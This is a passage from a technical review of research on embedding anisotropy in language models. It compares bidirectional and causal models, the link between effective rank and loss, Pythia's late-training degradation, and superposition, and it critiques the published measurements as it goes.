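In their main test, they ran PCA on hidden states from early in the training of ten models, then compared the gradient in the leading directions with the gradient in an equal number of perpendicular ones. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610M, the squared gradient was 21 times as large in the leading directions as in the perpendicular ones early in training, and 2.3 times as large late in training. Removing the leading directions usually made the gradients more isotropic than removing the perpendicular ones did.

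Much of this follows from how a gradient is computed. The gradient matrix is a sum of products between the backward signal and the centred hidden states, so it tends to be large in the directions where the hidden states vary most. Removing the strongest directions from almost any matrix also makes the rest more even. The results fit a process that preserves or strengthens existing anisotropy, but they don't show where that anisotropy came from or that syntax is responsible.

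### Spreading the training signal

Changing the training target is a more direct way to test the role of token frequency. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (Diehl Martinez et al., 2024) does this in a small bidirectional model with 12.75 million parameters and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Ordinary training sets the target y_k to 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Syntactic smoothing moves a share α from the correct token to the others, giving most of it to tokens with a similar distribution over parts of speech. When the correct token is a verb, the embedding rows of rare verbs therefore also get a small pull towards the hidden state.

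They compared this with ordinary label smoothing, which divides α equally. Even ordinary smoothing stops training from pushing the rows of unused tokens away from h indefinitely. With an α of 0.2, each wrong token has a target probability of about 0.00002, and its row moves back towards h whenever its probability falls below that.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured the mean cosine similarity between hidden states, averaged over all eight layers. They also measured frequency bias, using pairs of sentences that differ in a few words and in which only one sentence is grammatical. The bias is the model's accuracy on pairs where the grammatical sentence has the more common words, minus its accuracy on pairs where the grammatical sentence has the rarer words.

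| Training method | Mean cosine | Frequency bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.513 | 9.8 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.403 | 2.7 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.338 | −0.2 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α falling from 0.8 to 0 | 0.310 | 5.2 |

Smoothing reduced both, and the syntactic version lowered the mean cosine further. But ordinary label smoothing achieved more than half of the largest reduction in mean cosine, so that much didn't depend on syntax. All the cosines come from hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show whether the embedding table changed.

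Diehl Martinez and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between the two measures across checkpoints from the second half of training. Among the finished models from all eight training variants, the correlation is about 0.60, and it falls to 0.16 when the ordinary model is excluded. The variant with the lowest mean cosine still had about half of the original frequency bias.

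## Do bidirectional models have more isotropic embeddings than causal ones?

Researchers have not shown that bidirectional models have more isotropic embedding tables than causal ones. The idea comes mainly from comparisons of hidden states, where BERT is more isotropic than GPT-2 by several measures. But some other bidirectional models have extremely anisotropic hidden states, and the main comparison of embedding tables used music models that also differed in their training data and objective.

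### Mean cosine similarity in BERT and GPT-2

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the mean cosine similarity between hidden states in GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, an older bidirectional model built from recurrent networks. Each layer's estimate came from 1,000 randomly chosen word occurrences.

In GPT-2, the mean cosine was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and climbed to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also had mean cosines above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its letters and ignores the rest of the sentence. Their values were higher in the upper layers, although BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic by this measure than its last. Ethayarajh concluded that anisotropy is inherent to adding context, or at least a by-product of it. All three models add context, so this conclusion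 doesn't imply that bidirectional attention prevents anisotropy.

The measurements don't apply to the embedding tables either. GPT-2's hidden states lie so far from the origin that a mean cosine near 1 gives little information about how they vary around their mean.

Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, compared four 12-layer models with 768-dimensional embeddings. GPT-2 and XLNet had much higher mean cosine similarities than BERT and ELECTRA. Bihani and Rayz classify GPT-2 and XLNet as unidirectional and attribute the difference to learning context from only one direction.

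XLNet doesn't fit the causal label well. It learns to predict tokens in many orders, so during training it uses context from both sides. Moving it to the bidirectional group would leave GPT-2 as the only causal model in the comparison, and one of the three bidirectional models would then be highly anisotropic.

ELECTRA's low mean cosine is also misleading. Bihani and Rayz found that its hidden states formed dense, separate clusters, which can have a low average cosine if they point in different directions. In plots of the top two principal components, BERT and XLNet looked spread out while GPT-2 and ELECTRA looked tightly clustered, a different grouping from the one the cosines give.

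### Variance around the mean

The gap between BERT and GPT-2 remains in a measure that the offset doesn't affect, the share of variance held by the ten strongest principal components. Bihani and Rayz found that this share was 17% to 24% in BERT and up to 97% in GPT-2, where most of it lay in the first component, especially in layers 3 to 8.

These shares limit the possible IsoScores. BERT's must lie between about 0.02 and 0.34, while GPT-2's can be at most 0.013 in a layer where ten components hold 97% of the variance. XLNet's variance was fairly spread out until its last layer, where the first component held 66.1%, which caps its IsoScore there at 0.002.

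Rudman and colleagues' IsoScores for hidden states on Wikipedia text also suggest that BERT is more isotropic than the GPT models, although the scores were below 0.18 for all four models tested: GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They write that GPT and GPT-2 do not use even one dimension evenly. Their formula for the number of dimensions used evenly can't give less than one, so they presumably mean that the scores were close to zero. If so, the highest scores came from BERT or DistilBERT. IsoScore did not fall noticeably from the early layers to the late ones, although mean cosine makes the upper layers look less isotropic than the lower ones.

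Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, compared more models using a simpler measure. They centre the hidden states, compute the singular values σ_k and define

anisotropy = σ₁² / Σ σ_k².

Anisotropy here is the share of the embeddings' variance in the strongest direction. On English Wikipedia text, it followed a bell-shaped curve across the layers of causal models such as GPT-2, Llama 2, OPT and Falcon, peaking in the middle layers. It was much more even across the layers of the bidirectional models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

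A low value on this measure doesn't guarantee isotropy. If hidden states fill 20 of 768 directions evenly, the strongest direction holds only 5% of the variance, but the IsoScore is 0.025. GPT-2 also peaks in a different layer on this measure than on mean cosine similarity, which is highest in the last layer. The near-perfect similarity in that layer probably comes more from a shared offset than from variance along a single direction.

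A few very long hidden states could produce the bell shape in causal models. Suppose one hidden state in 500 is 100 times as long as the others, and the long ones all point in the same direction. That direction then accounts for about 95% of the variance, whichever way the other 499 point. In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is an obvious one to check. Repeating the measurement without the first token and the longest hidden states would show whether the middle layers are anisotropic for ordinary tokens too.

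Razzhigaev and colleagues also tracked several causal models during training. In BLOOM-3B and Pythia-2.8B, anisotropy grew and then levelled off. The TwoNN dimension, averaged over layers, rose sharply early in training and declined later. They reported training curves only for causal models, so the same changes might occur in bidirectional ones.

Causal models also differ a lot from each other. TinyLlama-1.1B had a higher TwoNN dimension than BLOOM-1.1B, both at its peak and at the end of training, although they have about the same number of parameters. BLOOM has a vocabulary of 250,680 tokens and trained on 341 billion tokens, while TinyLlama has a vocabulary of 32,000 and trained on 3 trillion. BERT and GPT-2 also differ in vocabulary and training data, so we can't attribute the gap between them to attention alone.

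### Bidirectional models that use few dimensions

Protein models show how anisotropic a bidirectional model can be. They treat a protein as a text and each amino acid as a token. *A Look at the Isotropy of Pretrained Protein Language Models* (Hakim, Roy and Rahman, 2025) calculated IsoScores from one vector for each of about 570,000 proteins. The last column of the table below converts each score back to a participation ratio.

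| Model | Width | IsoScore | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtBERT | 1,024 | 0.0017 | 2.7 |
| ProtBERT-BFD | 1,024 | 0.0040 | 5.1 |
| ProtXLNet | 1,024 | 0.0015 | 2.5 |
| ProteinBERT | 512 | 0.231 | 119 |

ProtBERT and ProtBERT-BFD both use BERT's architecture but differ from each other in training data. That difference alone may have nearly doubled the number of effective dimensions. ProteinBERT has its own architecture and also learned from protein annotations, which Hakim and colleagues suggest made it more isotropic.

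These scores aren't directly comparable with those of text models. For the three models with 1,024 coordinates, each protein's vector is the average of its hidden states, which removes the variation within a protein. When Hakim and colleagues scored the hidden states of each amino acid separately, these models used about 14 dimensions on average, still less than 2% of their width. The study didn't include a causal protein model, so it shows only that bidirectional attention is not enough to make hidden states isotropic.

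Hakim and colleagues consider the three protein models with ordinary text-model architectures more anisotropic than text models, and ProteinBERT more isotropic. For the comparison, they cite IsoScores of 0.11 for BERT and 0.18 for GPT from Rudman and colleagues, which would make GPT more isotropic than BERT. The quoted figures are probably wrong, because a score of 0.18 corresponds to about 139 of 768 dimensions, while Rudman and colleagues state that GPT uses hardly one.

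Bidirectional models can also have high mean cosines. The small bidirectional model in Diehl Martinez and colleagues' smoothing experiments reached 0.51, not far below the 0.6 in GPT-2's middle layers. Changing only the model's training targets lowered this value. Some of the speech models with high mean cosines, such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, are bidirectional.

### Comparisons within one model

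Google's text model T5 has a bidirectional encoder that reads the input and a causal decoder that writes the output. Both come from the same training run, so they allow a closer comparison than BERT and GPT-2 do. In *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, an earlier version of their work on self-attention, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) found extremely high mean cosines in the decoders of T5 and ByT5, a variant that reads and writes bytes.

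T5's encoder and decoder differ in more than the direction of attention. The decoder's last hidden states have to predict tokens, while the encoder's only have to provide useful information to the decoder. The decoder also attends to the encoder's output, in addition to its own earlier positions. Either difference could affect the mean cosine, so the T5 comparison supports a link between causal attention and anisotropy but doesn't isolate the effect of causal attention.

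An experiment with Llama models found the opposite of what this link would predict. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied versions of Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a causal model, that other researchers had converted to bidirectional attention. Those researchers let each position also attend to later ones, then trained the model further to predict masked tokens, each from the hidden state at the position before it.

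The bidirectional version had a higher mean cosine than the original in every layer, although Feng and colleagues had expected the conversion to reduce anisotropy. They describe this result in their conclusion as an increase in isotropy, but a higher mean cosine indicates a decrease.

They also tested versions with additional contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. Among the Llama versions, mean cosines were lowest after unsupervised contrastive training and highest after supervised training. All of these versions had bidirectional attention, so the training objective must have caused the difference.

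The conversion is harder to interpret because it combined a switch to bidirectional attention with extra training. A fair control would give the original model the same extra training with causal attention. A short conversion may also have different effects from using bidirectional attention throughout training. Feng and colleagues measured only the mean cosine, so the converted model may have gained a larger offset without its variance becoming less even.

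### Embedding tables in the music study

The most direct comparison of learned embedding tables comes from Fradet and colleagues, who trained causal models to generate piano music and bidirectional models of the same depth and width to classify it. The table below gives the causal model's value first and the bidirectional model's second. PVm is like PVDm but keeps duration as a separate token.

| Vocabulary | IsoScore, TSD | IsoScore, REMI | PCA dimension, TSD | PCA dimension, REMI |
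|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tokens | 0.899 / 0.925 | 0.883 / 0.730 | 62 / 44 | 66 / 45 |
| BPE, 1,000 | 0.919 / 0.981 | 0.953 / 0.986 | 100 / 113 | 99 / 102 |
| BPE, 5,000 | 0.965 / 0.989 | 0.962 / 0.989 | 131 / 145 | 119 / 119 |
| BPE, 10,000 | 0.973 / 0.991 | 0.973 / 0.993 | 132 / 164 | 118 / 118 |
| BPE, 20,000 | 0.976 / 0.993 | 0.981 / 0.995 | 146 / 187 | 122 / 137 |
| PVm | 0.987 / 0.961 | 0.989 / 0.961 | 71 / 52 | 67 / 52 |
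| PVDm | 0.945 / 0.898 | 0.942 / 0.909 | 38 / 98 | 39 / 87 |

Fradet and colleagues conclude that their bidirectional models learn more isotropic embeddings than their causal ones. The bidirectional models have higher IsoScores in all eight comparisons with BPE, but lower IsoScores in all four comparisons with PVm and PVDm, and a much lower IsoScore with the basic REMI tokens.

The bidirectional model has the higher PCA dimension in eight of the 14 comparisons and the lower one in four, with two ties. In three comparisons, the model with the higher PCA dimension has the lower IsoScore. The bidirectional tables for PVDm, for instance, have lower IsoScores but more than twice the PCA dimension.

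The PCA dimensions are again the safer evidence, because the reported IsoScores don't fit the published formula. With BPE, the bidirectional models' PCA dimension is 13 to 41 higher than the causal models' for TSD and 0 to 15 higher for REMI. The attention was the same in both formats, so it can't by itself explain why the gap differs between them.

FisherS estimates a higher dimension for the bidirectional models in all 14 comparisons. With 20,000 TSD tokens, for example, its estimate is 21.4 for the bidirectional model and 10.8 for the causal one. However, FisherS ignores differences in variance between the components it keeps, so this result is not evidence that the bidirectional models' embeddings are more isotropic.

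### What else differed between the music models

The causal models trained on about 1,000 classical piano performances. The bidirectional models trained on about 30,000 deduplicated songs from many genres and with many instruments, so their vocabularies also needed instrument tokens. BPE merges depend on the data, so two vocabularies of 20,000 tokens contain different combinations of notes.

The change of data could explain the large gap for PVDm, because many of its tokens never occur in the piano music. A larger and more varied collection should use more of them, which would raise the PCA dimension if training pushes the embeddings of unused tokens together. Counting the tokens that occur in each collection would test this explanation.

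The causal models were also trained to predict every next token, while the bidirectional models recovered the 15% of tokens in each sequence that had been hidden or replaced, and judged whether the second half of the sequence belonged with the first. With 128 sequences of roughly 320 tokens per step, a causal model makes about 4 billion predictions in 100,000 steps and a bidirectional one makes 0.6 billion. Fewer predictions might leave the rows of the bidirectional embedding tables closer to their random starting values, which would make the tables look more isotropic. The size of this effect is uncertain, partly because Fradet and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which may have come at a different step for each model.

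They describe their result as similar to Ethayarajh's finding for text models. However, Ethayarajh measured the mean cosine of hidden states, while they measured the IsoScore of learned tables, so one result doesn't confirm the other.

Fradet and colleagues also point to plots in which the bidirectional models' embeddings seem to take up more space. They made these plots with UMAP, which reduces embeddings to two or three dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring points together. UMAP doesn't preserve variance, so the area the points cover in the plot is not evidence of isotropy.

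### BERT's table beside those of causal text models

The mathematics of training gives no clear reason to expect bidirectional models to have more isotropic embedding tables than causal ones. BERT and GPT-2 both predict tokens with a softmax over the whole vocabulary, so Adam can shift the mean output row of either model in the same way. The type of attention affects the updates only indirectly, by changing the hidden states, the predicted probabilities and the gradients that reach the input rows.

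Published figures allow a rough comparison of real text models. If BERT's embedding rows have similar lengths, Hadfield's figures imply a mean cosine of about 0.44 when the unused placeholders are excluded. Of the six causal models Shravan measured, SmolLM2-135M has a slightly higher value and the other five have far lower ones.

BERT looks more isotropic than a causal model of its own size. The mean of its embedding rows is 66% as long as the rows are on average, compared with 82% for Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's 125-million-parameter model trained with standard Adam on 20 billion tokens. But in their models with more than a billion parameters, the figure is between 40% and 45%. BERT therefore falls within the range for causal models, and the variation among causal models is larger than any clear difference between causal and bidirectional models.

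Hadfield's dimension measure, which removes the offset, doesn't favor BERT either. In his largest samples, which have about 13 rows per column for both models, the measured dimension was 85% of the table's width for BERT and more than 90% for the causal DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A random table would score about 98% in each case, so the causal model's table is slightly closer to random by this measure. But the models differ in almost everything else, including size, vocabulary and training data, and a result close to random could partly reflect poorly trained rows.

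Bernas and colleagues also measured how token frequency correlates with the movement of embedding table rows, a separate property from isotropy. The correlation was about −0.5 in the causal models, but in the bidirectional models it was about −0.2 (EuroBERT-210M) and 0.1 (EuroBERT-610M).

Bernas and colleagues suggest two causes other than attention. EuroBERT's training masked half of the tokens, and its developers balanced the data across languages, which may have kept the most common tokens from dominating. EuroBERT also seems atypical of bidirectional models in their gradient measurements. The early ratio between leading and perpendicular directions was 21 in EuroBERT-610M's middle layer, compared with 66 for ModernCamemBERT, which is also bidirectional, and 59 for the causal OLMo-1B.

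### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would train bidirectional and causal models with the same tokenizer, text, width, depth, optimizer, weight decay and initial weights. Either all the models would tie their input and output embedding tables, or all would keep them separate. Several runs of each design would show how much the results vary by chance.

Two models are not enough, because attention and objective normally change together. A model with ordinary bidirectional attention can't learn next-token prediction properly, since it can see the answer in its input. A causal model, however, can learn to fill in masked tokens using only the text before them. Three designs would therefore separate the two causes:

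| Attention | Objective |
|---|---|
| Causal | Predict the next token |
| Causal | Fill in masked tokens |
| Bidirectional | Fill in masked tokens |

Any consistent difference between the two masked models would come from attention, while a difference between the two causal models would come from the objective. A model that masks 15% of its tokens makes far fewer predictions from the same text than one that predicts every next token, so researchers could compare the models once after equal amounts of text and again after equal numbers of predictions.

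Researchers would then need to report the mean cosine separately from the eigenvalues of the centred embedding table, and take the same measurements at initialization. Splitting the rows by token frequency would show whether a table is more isotropic only because more of its rows are poorly trained. Hidden states need a separate comparison that uses the same text and positions in every model.

Comparing existing models could partly answer the question without new training. The Ettin family includes bidirectional and causal models trained on the same data, which removes one of the largest differences in the music study. Their training objectives still differ, so either the attention or the objective could cause a difference in isotropy between their embedding tables. If there were no difference, it would be hard to argue that bidirectional models generally have more isotropic tables.

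## Does a fuller embedding space mean a better model?

A fuller embedding space often goes with a better model, but experiments have not shown that it makes the model better. Training settings such as batch size affect both how full the output table looks and how accurate the model is, and the two need not change together. How much spread is useful also depends on the task. Sorting texts into two classes takes very few directions, while choosing the next token from 50,000 candidates takes many.

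### The 108-model study

The largest controlled test comes from Kulkarni and colleagues, who trained 108 small causal models and compared the effective rank of each output table with the model's performance. The models follow the OLMo design and learned from the Pile, the public text collection that EleutherAI also used for Pythia. They come in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embedding tables, with widths from 64 to 768. All have six layers and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. For each size, the researchers varied five settings:

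| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size, in sequences of 2,048 tokens | 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 |
| Weight decay | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Learning rate, relative to the recommended rate | 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Final learning rate, as a share of the peak | 0, 1%, 10% |
| Training tokens | 8, 32, 64 and 128 billion |

This makes 18 settings per size, although the same baseline appears in all five rows, so only 14 of them differ.

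Across all the models, effective rank and loss had a rank correlation of −0.70, so models with fuller embedding tables were generally better. Some of this correlation reflects size, since larger models tended to have lower losses and higher effective ranks. When Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for the training settings, the correlation shrank to −0.13, small enough to be due to chance. Effective rank also did not improve a prediction of loss based on model size, compute and number of tokens. The correlation remained clear only among the 75-million-parameter models (−0.48), a group of just 18.

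The weak correlation doesn't prove that rank is irrelevant. The settings determine much of a table's rank, so controlling for them leaves little variation in rank to compare. If a large batch improved a model by raising its table's rank, this analysis would attribute the improvement to the batch size.

The individual cases are more convincing. Models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5 had effective ranks from 40% to 80% of their width, and models with 4 million parameters and a loss of about 6.5 had ranks from 10% to 80%. The worst models were those trained with very high learning rates, not those with the lowest ranks. Similarly, genre accuracy in the music study fell as the measured dimension rose.

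### What raises the rank

As batch size grew, effective rank consistently rose, most clearly in the smaller models, while loss fell and then rose. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients of small batches and push many rows in similar directions. The number of updates may matter too. Training on 8 billion tokens takes about 122,000 updates at a batch size of 32 but only about 7,600 at 512. With fewer updates, the rows may stay closer to their random starting values, and a random table has almost full rank. This would fit the study's many models with high rank and poor loss, most of which trained on little data in large batches.

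Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, but the two smallest sizes had their lowest losses with weak decay. Ending training at 10% of the peak learning rate kept the rank higher than ending at 1% or zero, but made the loss worse. Runs with more training data had higher rank and lower loss, but they also used larger batches, from 32 sequences for 8 billion tokens to 512 for 128 billion, so the extra data may not have caused the higher rank.

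Tying the input and output tables raised the rank at all three model sizes that Kulkarni and colleagues tested. The loss got slightly worse at 4 million parameters (from 6.68 to 6.78) and 28 million (from 4.97 to 5.00), and slightly better at 75 million (from 4.62 to 4.59).

### How much of the lost rank is a shared offset?

Effective rank may predict loss poorly partly because this version doesn't subtract the mean row. If the rows of a table have similar lengths, their mean cosine gives the minimum share of the total squared length that lies along the dominant direction. That minimum sets an upper limit on the effective rank, which the table reaches only if the rest of the squared length is spread evenly over the remaining directions. The limits below are calculated from the published mean cosines of three untied models.

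| Parameters | Width | Mean cosine | Reported effective rank | Highest rank possible with this cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 64 | 0.91 | 49% | 55% |
| 28M | 384 | 0.79 | 74% | 79% |
| 75M | 768 | 0.66 | 85% | 88% |

In all three models, the offset alone accounts for most of the gap between the reported rank and 100%. Since softmax cancels such an offset, most of the apparent collapse in these embedding tables can't hurt the model directly. Repeating the study with centred tables would show whether rank predicts loss any better once the offset is removed.

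### Quantization and fine-tuning

Low rank did correlate with worse results after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Among the 4-million-parameter models, the loss after quantization rose almost steadily as effective rank fell. The models trained with the weakest weight decay had extremely low ranks and good losses before quantization, but got much worse after it. The pattern was weaker at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million.

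The low rank may not have caused the damage from quantization. Weak weight decay lets weights throughout the model grow large, and large, uneven weights are harder to store accurately in a few bits. GPTQ, the quantization method in the study, is mostly used on the transformer layers, and many users leave the output table at full precision. If Kulkarni and colleagues did the same, the errors came from other weights, and the collapsed table only reflected how the model was trained.

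Effective rank did not reliably predict how well the models learned Python code during fine-tuning. The models with weak weight decay, which had the most collapsed embedding tables, tended to have the lowest loss on the original kind of text after fine-tuning.

### Why do small Pythia models get worse late in training?

Several small Pythia models perform worse at the end of training than earlier. In Pythia-160M, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% at the best checkpoint to 73.4% at the last. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found rising losses in models of up to 410 million parameters and attributed them to the narrow output table.

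Their explanation starts from the softmax bottleneck. A matrix whose rows are a model's scores for every possible context has a rank of at most d, because each row comes from a hidden state of d numbers. If real language needs a higher rank, no choice of weights can reproduce its probabilities exactly. To estimate the required rank, Godey and colleagues counted which tokens follow each sequence of four tokens in several text collections. They needed 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to halve the error in approximating the resulting probabilities, and 10,000 to 15,000 to make it negligible.

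They also froze several pretrained models and trained new output tables of limited rank on their last hidden states. Performance got noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the model's size. This shows that the hidden states of wide models carry useful information in many directions. A model that is narrow from the start could learn to arrange its hidden states differently, so the same threshold may not apply to it.

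During training, the singular values of the small Pythia models' output tables became more even until they were almost equal. Then one suddenly grew far larger than the rest, and the loss worsened at about the same time. By effective rank, these tables looked fullest shortly before this happened. The timing fits the bottleneck explanation, but the model sizes don't match perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model also got worse, although only models of up to 160 million parameters developed a high mean cosine in their last hidden states.

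Kulkarni and colleagues tested this explanation by training an OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The only architectural difference was that Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward steps of each layer in parallel, while the OLMo model runs them in sequence. Pythia-14M's loss rose near the end of training as its effective rank dropped sharply, but neither happened in the OLMo model. A second OLMo run, with 8 billion tokens and a small batch size, ended with a much lower rank, but its loss still didn't rise.

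This is strong evidence against a simple version of the bottleneck explanation. Pythia-14M's embeddings have only 128 dimensions. If that narrowness were enough to cause the failure, a model with the same configuration should have failed too. The bottleneck could still limit how good a small model gets without making it worse over time.

Kulkarni and colleagues go further, concluding that low rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for late degradation. Their runs support the claim that it isn't sufficient, though the low-rank run was short and might have degraded later. The runs don't show that low rank is unnecessary, because none of them degraded while keeping a high rank. The researchers suspect that Pythia's parallel layers contributed to its degradation, and note that its output table had a much larger top singular value than those of the OLMo versions.

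### Do directions with little variance matter?

An embedding table could have many weak directions that the model never uses, and removing or bypassing them would test this more directly than correlating rank with loss. Kataiwa and colleagues addressed this question with their LoRA test on Pythia-410M's input table. They tried nine ranks between 8 and 128, each with five passes through WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity improved sharply around rank 25, close to the table's estimated intrinsic dimension.

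The match is probably a coincidence. Quemy's corrected estimate for the same table is only about 9.5. The rank a correction needs depends on how the table has to change for the new text, while the intrinsic dimension describes the current table. Kataiwa and colleagues caution against treating the remaining dimensions as entirely wasted, since fine-tuning might use them.

Other experiments delete dimensions outright, mostly from text embeddings, the single vectors that search systems compute for whole passages. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept only the first few coordinates of each vector. For gte-Qwen2, a model with 3,584 coordinates, the results depended on the task:

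- In classification, eight coordinates were almost as good as all of them. With just two, the model scored 76.3, ahead of the full 1,024 coordinates of the smaller E5-large at 75.7.
- In clustering, 128 coordinates cost about 0.8 points, while the same cut cost E5-large about 13.
- In retrieval, 512 coordinates cost about 1.5 points, and accuracy kept falling with further cuts.

Choosing coordinates at random worked about as well. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a similar result from Takeshita and colleagues, who randomly removed up to half of the coordinates with only minor losses in retrieval and classification.

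These results don't show that the weak directions are useless, because removing coordinates is not the same as removing principal components. If vectors vary mainly in 20 directions and each direction is spread across thousands of coordinates, a few dozen coordinates are enough to tell the vectors apart. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) instead removed whole directions from models that embed images and captions in a shared space. Removing the directions identified as noise did not affect image classification, but removing the same number of random directions usually did.

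An older experiment on word vectors compared high-variance and low-variance directions more directly. Raunak, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, split 300-dimensional GloVe, Word2vec and fastText vectors into their top, middle and bottom 100 principal components. The top group held 53% to 75% of the variance and the bottom group 9% to 15%. The researchers averaged the word vectors in each sentence and trained a simple classifier on the averages.

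The bottom components beat the top ones in only two of 27 comparisons, but on average they were just 3 points less accurate. They were better at some tests of grammar, such as predicting the depth of a sentence's syntax tree with fastText, where their accuracy was 56.8%, against 50.7% for the top components. Variance is therefore a poor guide to how much a direction matters. A classifier or a transformer layer can enlarge a weak signal by giving it a larger weight. A PCA threshold that discards the last 10% of the variance may remove information the model needs.

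### The case for anisotropy

Pushing a model towards isotropy, so that its embeddings fill the space more fully, does not always improve it. Rudman and Eickhoff added their IsoScore* penalty to the fine-tuning of BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, and increasing isotropy usually made performance worse. Reducing it gave better average scores than ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 comparisons, with one tie.

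The gains were small, about a third of a point on average and never more than 1.3. The penalty also added settings to tune, and tuning more settings can by itself raise the best score a little. Tuning less easily explains the overall trend, in which performance tended to fall as isotropy rose. But the penalty acted on hidden states during fine-tuning, so the results don't show how it would affect an embedding table or a model trained with it from the start.

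*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024) offers a reason for such results. A classifier works best when texts with the same label form tight groups, and Mickus et al. argue that a set of vectors with well-defined clusters can't be isotropic. To test this, they adjusted sentence and word vectors directly to improve classification on four data sets. As training went on, the clusters became clearer and IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98.

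The argument does not hold in general. If tight clusters sit one unit from the origin in both directions along every axis, they are perfectly distinct, but the variance is the same in every direction and the IsoScore is 1. The proof fails because it replaces IsoScore with the sum of all squared distances between points, which measures the size of the cloud, not its shape.

A narrower version of the claim does hold when there are few classes. If each of k classes collapses to a single point, the points span at most k − 1 directions, so the IsoScore in n dimensions can't exceed (k − 2)/(n − 1). With two classes it must be zero, and with five classes in 768 dimensions it is at most 0.004. Seven of Rudman and Eickhoff's nine tasks have two to five classes, so we would expect anisotropy to help on those. Next-token prediction has tens of thousands of classes, far more than the embedding table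 has columns, so this limit no longer applies.

Researchers who favour isotropy mostly cite gains on other kinds of task. In their review of earlier work, Mickus and colleagues list gains in word similarity, document retrieval and transfer between languages, all of which depend on small differences in similarity. Rudman and Eickhoff reply that many of these studies only moved the mean of the vectors, which changes cosines but not isotropy. That is a fair objection to how the studies measured isotropy, but it doesn't refute the reported gains.

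Raunak and colleagues also found that removing the strongest principal components, a popular way to improve word similarity scores, hurt translation. For Galician to English, removing four components lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 15.9 to 13.2.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that how fully a single model uses its embedding space can depend on the task. They gave gte-Qwen2 the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different prompts. Its IsoScore was 0.005 with classification prompts and 0.078 with search-query prompts, equivalent to about 20 and 280 effective dimensions. The model seems to spread its vectors more widely when the task needs finer distinctions. E5-large, which is weaker at classification, had an IsoScore of about 0.20, so a model can be much more isotropic without being better.

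### More tokens than dimensions

Work on superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, suggests that a wide embedding table can be useful even when its estimated intrinsic dimension is low. Only d vectors can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, so 50,000 token vectors must overlap if the table has fewer dimensions than that, but extra width lets them overlap less.

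*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies this question with a toy model that compresses up to 10,240 features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them. A modified weight decay controls how many features the model represents. The loss comes from the omitted features when the model represents only the most common ones, and from overlaps between feature vectors when it represents them all. Overlaps cause errors because an active feature also slightly activates every feature whose vector isn't perpendicular to its own.

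The overlaps can't be arbitrarily small. For ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is at least

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))),

which is close to 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. For a table of GPT-2's size, this is about 0.036. The error grows with the square of the overlap, so the loss should fall in proportion to 1/m. The toy models followed this rule for a wide range of feature frequencies.

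Liu and colleagues then treated tokens as features and examined the output tables of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models. The average squared cosine between rows fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. Across the four families, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91. Given how often tokens occur in real text, the toy model would predict a much slower fall if the models stored only common tokens.

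The output tables are weaker evidence than the exponent, because an untrained random table also has an average squared cosine of about 1/m and no zero rows. The loss comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, because wider models in these families are usually also deeper and have more parameters in every layer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, conclude that the measurements support one reading of the output table but don't show why loss falls throughout the network.

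A model can use superposition and still have a low nearest-neighbour dimension. An average squared cosine near 1/m, where m is the width, means the uncentred participation ratio grows with the width, while the nearest-neighbour estimate can stay near 10. Extra columns can move thousands of unrelated tokens further apart without changing the small neighbourhoods used for that estimate. Kataiwa and colleagues' "redundancy" of 98% therefore doesn't measure how many columns a model could lose.

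The limited-rank output tables that Godey and colleagues trained fit the 1/m rule less well. Pythia-1B is 2,048 numbers wide, so cutting the rank to 1,000 should roughly double the loss from overlaps if the rule applied to the output table alone. But they saw little effect until the rank fell below about 1,000. Much of the benefit of extra width may therefore come from the transformer layers, whose parameter counts grow with the square of the width, and less from the extra room between tokens.
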